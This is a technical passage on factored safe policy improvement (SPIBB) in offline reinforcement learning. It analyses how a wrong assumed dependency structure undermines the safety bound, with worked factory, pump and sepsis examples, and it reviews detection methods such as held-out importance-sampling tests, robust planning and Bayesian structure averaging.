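This kind of error matters most when one part is a backup for the other. Suppose running a plant at full load earns 10 but costs 200 if both parts fail, while half load earns 5 without any risk. Under the factored model, full load earns 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 8 on average, so the algorithm selects it. The true average is 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10. If the plant needed both parts to run, the model would instead overestimate the risk of failure, at 19% rather than 10%, and the algorithm could miss an improvement.

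Learning the structure from the batch does not let the algorithm represent correlated failures, because each learner predicts only one factor and the algorithm still multiplies the predictions. Flat SPIBB can represent them because it counts whole next states. Parametric SPIBB can too, as long as its labels are right, because it estimates distributions over whole next states.

### An in-degree bound set too low

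The structure learners take the in-degree d from the user. If d is too high, the candidate parent sets contain unnecessary parents, which only increase the amount of data needed. If d is too low, no candidate set contains all the parents of the most connected factor, and the safety theorem in *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* no longer applies.

The k-meteorologists learner can then make the same mistake as the forgetful expert. Suppose the material also matters. When run fast, a sound machine fails with probability 0.05 on soft material and 0.25 on hard material, and a worn one fails with probability 0.9 on either. Half the fast runs use hard material, and 1% use a worn machine.

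With d = 1, the learner must choose one of the two parents. Knowing the material reduces the average squared error by 0.0098, but knowing the wear reduces it by only 0.0056, because so few runs are on a worn machine. With enough data, the learner therefore discards wear, and it again predicts a failure rate of 0.0585 for a worn machine on soft material.

SL would not make this mistake, even with d = 1, because it checks every candidate in combination with each of the others, including material with wear. It therefore returns "I don't know" until it has enough samples of both. But these combinations contain at most 2d factors. Suppose a light is on when an odd number of three switches are up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the others. Neither a single switch nor a pair gives any information about the light, so SL with d = 1 would confidently predict that it is on half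 the time.

### Wrongly tied parameters

In parametric SPIBB, a wrong label has the same effect as a missing parent. If a part fails more often when a machine is hot, but the expert gives every configuration the same label, the algorithm in effect ignores temperature.

Suppose a robot moves as intended with probability 0.9 on two cells of a grid and 0.3 on a third, but the expert gives all three the same label. With 80 samples from each cell and a threshold of 200, flat SPIBB copies the baseline on all of them. Parametric SPIBB pools the 240 samples, estimates the probability at 0.7, and treats this estimate as reliable in all three cells. The estimate is too low for the two good cells and much too high for the bad one. Parametric SPIBB also uses it for any cell with the same label that the baseline never visited, where the true probability could be anything.

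Game-based pruning can also go wrong if the expert's list of possible next states is incomplete. In the earlier example of the three routes, a robot could guarantee a value of 10 by taking the corridor, so the method deleted the stairs, which were worth at most 7.2. Suppose the expert overlooked a door in the corridor that is locked half the time, and the robot gains nothing further when it is locked. The corridor would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the deleted stairs could be the better route.

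### Adding structural error to the bound

All these mistakes add error that more data of the same kind does not remove. The derivation below extends the safety bound to include this error and is not part of the published SPIBB theory.

For a state-action pair (s,a), let P̄ be the distribution that the wrong model would predict if there were no sampling noise. Each component of P̄ is the average of the true distributions behind its pooled samples, weighted by how often each occurs in the batch. The structural error η is the largest L1 distance between P̄ and the true distribution P over all the pairs that escape bootstrapping. By the triangle inequality,

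‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≤ ‖P̂ − P̄‖₁ + ‖P̄ − P‖₁ ≤ ε + η.

The published count thresholds still keep the first part below ε, because the same kind of concentration bound holds for independent samples from different distributions, with their average in place of a single true distribution. (As before, the random sample counts require a small correction.) Replacing ε by ε + η in the safety theorem gives

ζ = 4(ε+η)V_max/(1−γ) − [ V(π, M̂) − V(π_b, M̂) ].

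The gap in the factored proof for long actions remains. The alternative bound from that discussion, which explicitly allows for errors on bootstrapped pairs, can include η in the same way.

*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) splits the error of a false factorisation into two parts that correspond to the examples above. One comes from "correlated transitions" and the other from "incomplete dependence", which means missing parents. Strehl's lemma bounds the second part by the sum of the errors of the individual components. If each of eight factors has a missing parent that causes an error of 0.00625, the total can reach 0.05.

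Even an η of 0.05 is enough to make the bound useless. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, V_max is 10, and the additional term is

4 × 0.05 × 10 / 0.1 = 20.

No policy can lose more than 10 in this environment. The estimated improvement cannot exceed 10 either, so the bound still rules out no possible loss after subtracting it. If the estimated improvement is zero, η must be below (1−γ)/4 for the bound to rule out any possible loss. That threshold is 0.025 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0025 for γ = 0.99.

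### Why the loss may be smaller

Part of the problem is that the SPIBB bound has large constants. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, state a classical bound for ordinary planning in a wrong model. If the L1 error is at most 0.05 for every state-action pair and the rewards are known, the resulting policy is at most

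γ × 0.05 × R_max/(1−γ)² = 4.5

worse than the optimal one, for the same rewards and discount factor. It cannot be further below the baseline than that. A possible loss of 4.5 out of 10 is still large, and the bound requires an accurate model everywhere, including in places that SPIBB would bootstrap.

Both bounds also assume that the largest error occurs at every step. In the factory, the error for a worn machine is close to 1.7, but if the machine were worn for only one job in 1,000, running it fast in that condition would lose less than 0.05 per job on average.

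Some errors do not affect the expected reward. In the example of two parts that fail together, the expected number of failures per step is 0.2 under both the true model and the factored one. If each working part gave a fixed reward and nothing else mattered, the L1 error of 0.36 would not change the value of any policy. SysAdmin also gives a fixed reward for each working machine, but a failure there makes neighbouring machines more likely to fail, so correlated failures could still change the values of later steps.

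A model can also estimate values wrongly and still rank the actions correctly. Tang and colleagues study models that add up the separate effects of the parts of an action, such as the drugs in a treatment. Suppose either of two drugs alone improves a patient's outcome by 1, and both together improve it by 2 + β. An additive model leaves out the interaction β. With equal numbers of samples for all four options, each estimate is off by |β|/4, but the model still picks the best treatment if β is −1 or higher.

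With β = −3, the drugs are harmful in combination, and the additive model recommends neither. The patient misses the benefit of a single drug but comes to no harm. But if doctors knew about the interaction and almost never prescribed both drugs, the model fits the other three options, predicts an outcome of 2 for the combination, and recommends it, when the true outcome is −1. Tang and colleagues also warn that wrong assumptions about independence can lead an algorithm to recommend drug combinations with adverse side effects.

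In the factory, the model's errors also do not cancel out when we compare the new policy with the baseline. M̂ predicts the baseline's average earnings exactly, because it averages over the same mixture of sound and worn machines that the baseline produced. The new policy changes this mixture, so the whole error is in the prediction of the new policy's earnings.

### Evidence from offline reinforcement learning

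A slightly wrong structure can be better than none when data are scarce. Suppose a worn machine running fast fails with probability 0.07 instead of 0.9. The pooled estimate then has a structural error of about 0.04 for the worn machine. An estimate from the 10 worn runs alone has an average L1 error of about 0.14, so pooling is more accurate. The separate estimate becomes as accurate as the pooled one at about 100 worn runs, which takes 10,000 fast runs. With more data than that, keeping the conditions separate is better.

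Tang and colleagues observed this kind of crossover in a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, a policy determines whether to give antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, so there are eight possible combinations. The factored method estimates a separate value for each treatment and adds them up. Adding them is not quite right for this simulator, because antibiotics and vasopressors both affect blood pressure.

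Tang and colleagues repeated each setting 10 times. When the recorded treatments were random, the factored method had a better median result than the unfactored one in batches of fewer than 5,000 episodes. With larger batches, the gap narrowed and the unfactored method eventually did better. They explain that random error shrinks with more data, but the bias from the false factorisation does not.

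The factored method had a larger advantage on small batches when the recorded policy seldom chose the best treatment. When that policy never chose it, the unfactored method did relatively poorly even with large batches. Factored SPIBB has a similar advantage with a deterministic baseline, and here the advantage appeared even though the assumed structure was not exactly right.

Tang and colleagues also applied the method to the records of 19,287 intensive-care patients. They estimated the new policy's value at 91.6 (standard error 2.1), compared with 90.3 for the clinicians. The difference is within the margin of error, and they could not test the policy on patients.

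These results concern a factorisation of action values, whereas factored SPIBB factorises the transitions. Lu and colleagues study false factorisations of transitions directly. In one experiment, they used an environment with four variables of five values each that did not factorise exactly, and compared three models over 200 trials:

- The model with four separate factors learned fastest, but had the largest remaining error.
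- The model with two groups of variables learned more slowly and had a smaller remaining error.
- The model without any factorisation was the slowest and eventually the most accurate.

Each model was therefore the best choice for some range of sample sizes.

The other test used a simulated wind farm with a battery. The state consists of the wind power, the electricity price and the battery's charge. Wind power weakly affects the next price, but the factored model ignores this effect. With 60,000 samples, about as many as a wind farm would collect in a year, the factored method's penalty costs were 19.3% lower than those of a method that used no structure.

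In these experiments, the algorithm could request a sample of any state and action. To estimate a factor, it sets the variables outside the factor's list to default values. In the factory, it might test only sound machines and estimate a failure rate of 0.05. An estimate from a fixed batch would instead mix the failure rates of machines in different conditions, in proportions that depend on how the baseline policy acted. Lu and colleagues measured the error in estimated values and the costs, but did not examine whether a new policy could be worse than an existing one.

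The 2024 preprint also gives a theorem in which the error consists of a part that shrinks with more samples and a bias that remains. If the rewards are exact, it calculates the bias as γ/(1−γ)² times the largest error in the probability of any single next state. This cannot be correct in general, because many tiny errors can add up. Suppose that ten yes/no factors always change so that an even number of them are "yes", with all such combinations equally likely. A model with independent factors gives every combination a probability of 1/1,024, so no single probability is wrong by more than 1/1,024. With γ = 0.9, the formula allows a bias of about 0.09. If the reward is 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one, the model underestimates the values by 4.5. The theorem would need the L1 error, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all next states and equals 1 in this example.

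None of this work tests factored SPIBB. Simão and Spaan gave their algorithm the correct structure in all three of their experiments with known structure. Their structure-learning experiments came closest to testing a wrong one, because the learners' candidates missed many parents on small batches. But the learners could still return "I don't know", in which case the algorithm copied the baseline, so those experiments do not measure what happens when factored SPIBB relies on a wrong structure supplied by an expert. Engelen and colleagues report losses from inaccurate pooled estimates, but in environments where the tied probabilities were in fact equal.

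## How can a wrong structure be detected or allowed for?

An operator who doubts the assumed structure can list more parents, check the structure against the batch, restrict which actions may change, test the finished policy, or plan for several possible models at once. Researchers have tried only a few of these safeguards with SPIBB.

### Listing doubtful parents

The simplest precaution is to include every variable that might be a parent. Adding a variable with v values to a factor's parents multiplies that factor's components by v, so each has 1/v as many samples on average. Adding a temperature with ten levels, for example, multiplies the data that factor needs by ten. The count threshold hardly changes, because |Q| appears only in the logarithm.

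In large systems this can be practical. Suppose the structure lists two unnecessary parents for every machine in a SysAdmin ring of 16. With ε = 0.1 and evenly spread data, the published thresholds then require about 375 million transitions instead of 84 million. That is still about a twentieth of what the tighter flat bound requires.

When the data are uneven, adding a parent can leave some cases with very few samples. In the factory example, only 1% of the fast runs were on worn machines, so listing wear as a parent leaves the worn case with 10 samples instead of half the total. The algorithm then rightly copies the baseline for that case.

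Adding parents does not help when factors fail together. The expert instead has to merge those factors into one whose values are the combinations of the original values. Merging two neighbouring machines in the ring gives a factor with four parents and 16 parent settings, twice as many as each machine had before. Merging two machines on opposite sides gives a factor with six parents and 64 settings.

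Simão and Spaan did not test their known-structure algorithm with unnecessary parents. Adding parents as a precaution also works only for variables that someone thought of and that appear in the batch.

### Comparing pooled and separate estimates

If the batch records a variable whose relevance is in doubt, the operator can split the pooled samples by its value and compare the results. In the factory, about 5% of the fast runs on sound machines failed, compared with about nine of the ten on worn machines, a difference that any reasonable test would detect.

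A smaller difference is much harder to detect. Suppose a worn machine fails 30% of the time, so that running it fast loses 8 per job on average, while running it slowly earns 3. With 10 runs on a worn machine, a test at the usual 5% level detects the problem only if at least three runs fail, so it misses the problem in 38% of such batches.

Testing many variables makes this worse. In the SysAdmin ring of 8 machines, each of the 576 components has five possible missing parents, which makes 2,880 comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each test would have to require at least six failures in ten runs. It would then detect the 30% failure rate only about 5% of the time.

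The test is weakest for actions the baseline seldom took in a given state, and a sensible baseline seldom takes an action in states where it is dangerous. For example, if the baseline never ran a worn machine fast, the data contain no outcomes of doing so for the test to compare.

False alarms do less harm than missed dependencies, since an unnecessary parent only increases the amount of data needed. It would therefore be safer to reverse the test and pool samples only after establishing from the batch that the separate distributions are close. Similarly, the k-meteorologists learner predicts only when its remaining candidates agree.

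But this takes a lot of data. By Weissman's inequality, estimating a worn machine's outcome distribution to within an L1 error of 0.1 takes about 740 samples at 95% confidence, or 74,000 fast runs if 1% of them are on worn machines. With that many samples, the algorithm could estimate the worn case separately, without pooling. Pooling saves data only if we assume that a variable that makes no difference in common situations also makes none in rare ones, and we cannot confirm that assumption from the batch.

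Correlated failures are easier to find if they occur during normal operation. If two parts always fail together, with probability 0.1 per step, a batch of 100 steps would contain about ten joint failures, while a model that assumes independent failures predicts about one.

### Requiring samples of the exact joint state

The algorithm could also require a minimum number of samples of the exact state-action pair. A pair would escape bootstrapping only if

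n_i(u_i,a) ≥ m_i for every factor X_i, and n(s,a) ≥ m₀.

Even with m₀ = 1, the rule prevents the failure in the pump example, because the baseline never started the third pump with both others on. In the factory, m₀ would have to be above 10. The rule also ensures that the batch contains at least m₀ runs of the long action that starts with the pair, which the proof for factored SPIBB fails to ensure.

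A low m₀ does not ensure an accurate prediction, because the estimate still comes from the pooled samples. m₀ would have to equal the full flat threshold to guarantee accuracy regardless of the structure, and the factored counts would then no longer reduce the number of samples needed.

In the building with six rooms, 100,000 samples of an action are spread over a million joint states, so about 90% of the states have no sample and would stay bootstrapped even with a low m₀. The algorithm could also no longer improve a deterministic baseline. Simão and Spaan did not test such a version.

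A compromise would be to require, for each variable outside a factor's parents, enough samples in which that variable and the parents all have their present values. In the ring of 8 machines, this halves the average count, whereas matching the whole state divides it by 32. The check would reveal where the batch has too little data to rule out a single missing parent, but not where it has too little to rule out a missing pair.

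### Testing the finished policy on held-out data

Instead of checking the model, the operator can check the policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, propose a method that sets part of the batch aside for this purpose:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to compute a single candidate policy.
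3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's value that holds with probability 1−δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is above the required performance, and otherwise report that the method found no solution.

The test set has to estimate the value of a policy that did not produce it. The method does this by importance sampling, which gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would produce more often. With n trajectories, the estimate is

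V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ R(τ) ∏ π(a_t|s_t)/π_b(a_t|s_t),

where the sum covers the trajectories τ, R(τ) is the total discounted reward of τ, and the product covers its steps. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so no model is necessary and a wrong structure cannot affect the result.

In the factory, this test would almost certainly reject the policy of always running fast. The baseline runs a worn machine fast only 1% of the time, so each of those jobs has a weight of 100. With 1,600 jobs in the test set, the estimate for the policy would be about −18.5 per job (with a standard error of 8), compared with 4.7 per job for the baseline.

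The weights have to use the baseline's true action probabilities. Suppose a human operator chose the speed after looking at the machine, but the batch does not record wear. Half of all jobs were fast, so every fast job would get a weight of 2, and the estimate would be 6.49, the same wrong value the factored model gives. Evaluating the policy on held-out data with a model missing the same parent would also give 6.49.

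#### Long trajectories

The weight is a product over time steps, so its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Suppose the baseline takes a certain action with probability 0.8 at every step, and the new policy always takes it. A trajectory has a nonzero weight only if the baseline took that action every time. Over 40 steps this has a probability of 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500. Over the 200 steps of a Taxi episode, practically no trajectories have a nonzero weight.

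SPIBB reduces this problem because the ratio is 1 wherever the new policy copies the baseline. If the policies differ in only five of the 40 steps, a third of the trajectories still count. Thomas and colleagues also limit their search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, mainly to avoid overfitting. In this example, moving a tenth of the way to the new policy would raise the probability of the action from 0.8 to 0.82. The variance of the weights over 40 steps would then be only about 0.1, but the improvement would also be smaller.

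The choice of lower bound matters because a few trajectories can have very large weights. In a simulation with a similar heavy-tailed distribution, Thomas and colleagues compared three bounds with a permitted error rate of 5%:

- A concentration inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials, which means it was much too cautious.
- Student's t-test was too cautious with few samples, but approached 5% as the number grew.
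- A bound based on resampling the data stayed close to 5% throughout.

Only the concentration inequality is strictly valid. The other two rest on approximations that can let the error rate exceed δ.

#### Actions that the baseline never took

If the baseline never took an action, no trajectory in the test set contains it. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to between 0 and 1, so the missing trajectories in effect count as having the worst possible return. This keeps the test safe but also makes it reject good policies. With a deterministic baseline, a policy that always takes a different first action from the baseline's would have an estimated value of zero, however good it was. The test would therefore block the improvements that only factored SPIBB can find.

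It also leaves less data for learning. Factored Π_b-SPIBB began to improve on the baseline in Taxi with 20 trajectories. If only a fifth of the batch were available for training, it would need a batch of 100.

Repeating the test with new candidates increases the risk of accepting a bad one. The original paper put the chance of at least one error over k rounds at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 at 20 rounds and is uninformative from then on.

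Any batch algorithm can supply the candidate policy for a held-out test, so factored SPIBB could too. Simão discusses held-out tests as an alternative to SPIBB, but his experiments do not combine the two. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) combines similar ideas for choices between two options. Its algorithm abstains in some cases, uses the baseline's choice in those cases, and then tests the improvement on held-out data. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

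### Planning for the worst model in a set

Robust planning means finding the policy with the best worst-case value over all models that are plausible given the data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this set of models the uncertainty set.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) builds such a set one component at a time. Each component may have any distribution within a range around its estimate, or any distribution at all if it has no samples. If the true environment is in the set with probability 1−β, then with at least that probability the policy's true value is no lower than its worst-case value in the set.

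This would prevent the failure in the pump example when the structure is correct. The batch has no samples of the pipe with all three pumps running, so the planner must allow for an immediate burst and does not start the third pump. The guarantee covers the new policy's value, not its improvement over the baseline, but an operator could compare the guaranteed value with the baseline's average return in the batch, which can be computed without a model.

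The main difficulty is computational, because the planner must account for every combination of component distributions. Multiplying the lower and upper limits separately is fast but allows impossible combinations. Suppose one machine stays up with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability that both stay up can be 0.18 only if the individual probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. The probability that only the first stays up must then be 0.42, but multiplying the limits separately also allows 0.14. Schnitzer and colleagues use linear constraints known as McCormick envelopes to exclude most of these impossible combinations.

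In their test on aircraft collision avoidance, a flat method processed a million trajectories. The factored methods reached the same guaranteed performance with far fewer:

| Method | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| Flat | 1,000,000 |
| Factored, adding up L1 errors | 300,000 |
| Factored, multiplying the limits | 100,000 |
| Factored, McCormick envelopes | 60,000 |

These experiments used the correct dependency function. If the function omits a parent, the planner's set of models can exclude the true environment. In the factory example, 1,000 runs pooled without regard to wear give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 10% for the failure rate. Even at 10%, running fast earns 3.9 per job, so the robust planner still runs worn machines fast.

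#### Making the set large enough

To cover a structural error η, the operator has to add η to the permitted L1 error. For a worn machine this means adding about 1.68. But the model does not distinguish worn machines from sound ones, so the operator would have to allow for a failure rate of 90% or more in both. Adding just 0.03 makes the planner run every machine slowly, which earns 3 per job, less than the baseline's 4.7. The operator could at least see from the robust value that the new policy was not a safe replacement.

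Robust planning can still give a useful guarantee when η is small. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.05, allowing for η lowers a policy's guaranteed value by at most 2.25 out of a possible 10, whereas the same η adds 20 to the SPIBB bound. If factors might fail together, the uncertainty set must also include distributions that are not products. For the two parts with a common power supply, allowing an L1 error of 0.36 around the joint prediction would be enough.

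The batch cannot reveal how large η is in rarely sampled cases, so the operator has to choose it by judgement.

Schnitzer and colleagues did not combine their method with SPIBB. Galesloot and colleagues used a robust model to filter out unsafe actions in SPIBB, but they built the model from flat counts. On four benchmarks, the filter usually prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case performance. The method requires a list of unsafe states and knowledge of which transitions are possible, but no factored structure.

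A similar filter could check the policy that factored SPIBB computes, but flat counts give wide ranges for the transition probabilities. With 50 samples of a state-action pair in the 8-machine network, and δ = 0.05 divided over all possible transitions, each estimated probability has a margin of error of about 0.41.

### Averaging over possible structures

A Bayesian method allows for a wrong structure by giving each possible structure a prior probability and updating these probabilities as data arrive, rather than committing to one. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (Ross and Pineau, 2012) applied this to networks like those in SysAdmin, where the agent did not know which computers were connected. Twelve computers have 66 possible connections and therefore 2⁶⁶ possible structures, so the algorithm works with a sample of 8 or 10 likely ones. It plans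 by simulating outcomes under these structures, using each in proportion to its probability.

In a row of 10 computers, the agent reached optimal performance within about 200 steps, as fast as an agent that knew the structure. In a densely connected network of 12 computers, it learned to predict the network faster than the agent that knew the structure, even though the structures it had learned were far from correct. Each computer in that network has at least six parents, so the correct model has many probabilities to estimate. Choosing an action took about five times as long as with a fixed structure. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) extends the approach to partially observable environments.

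With a fixed batch, the result can depend entirely on the prior. Suppose the factory's baseline never ran a worn machine fast, and sound machines fail 5% of the time. If wear matters, let every failure rate for worn machines be equally likely in advance, which gives an average of 50%. With a prior probability q that wear matters, the predicted failure rate is

0.05(1−q) + 0.5q.

Running fast looks better than running slowly if this is below 0.117, so the planner runs worn machines fast whenever q is below about 15%. A prior that favours simple structures could easily make q that low.

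Even a few samples help a great deal. If q = 9% and the batch contains 10 fast runs on worn machines, three of which failed, the probability that wear matters rises to about 46% and the predicted failure rate to 18%, so the planner runs worn machines slowly. The strict test for 2,880 comparisons would have required six failures.

Averaging over structures gives good performance on average across the prior, but no guarantee relative to the baseline. A more cautious method would sample many models, compare the new policy with the baseline in each, and keep the baseline if the new policy is worse in more than a fraction δ of them. With q = 9% and no worn runs, always running fast has about an 8% probability of being worse than the baseline. A check with δ = 0.05 would therefore reject it, even though it does better than the baseline on average.

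Ross and Pineau let their agent explore, so it could correct a wrong prior. They did not use a baseline, and Simão mentions their work only as a related approach to unknown structure.

### Information from outside the batch

When the baseline avoids an action completely, none of these methods can learn the action's effects from the batch. They either leave the policy unchanged there or rely on someone's judgement about the parents, η or the prior. An expert therefore has to confirm that each variable left off a factor's list of parents has no effect, both in normal operation and in the combinations that the baseline avoids.

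The baseline can suggest which dependencies the structure should include. If a hand-written rule runs sound machines fast and worn machines slowly, its designer probably had a reason to think wear affects the outcome. A cautious default would be to list every variable that influences the baseline's choice of an action as a parent of the factors the action affects, and to remove it only for a stated reason. This will sometimes add unnecessary parents, perhaps including the time since the last launch in the steel plant.

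Bench tests, a reliable simulator, or records from before the current policy could also supply the missing data. A small number of trials can be enough. If 25 fast runs on worn machines all succeeded, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 11.7%, the rate above which running slowly is better. If the true failure rate were 90%, the first or second run would probably reveal it, at a cost of 50 for the failed job.

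Trials are not an option when one mistake causes permanent damage. In the pump example, the first test with all three pumps running would burst the pipe, so the operator would need to know the pipe's pressure limit in advance.
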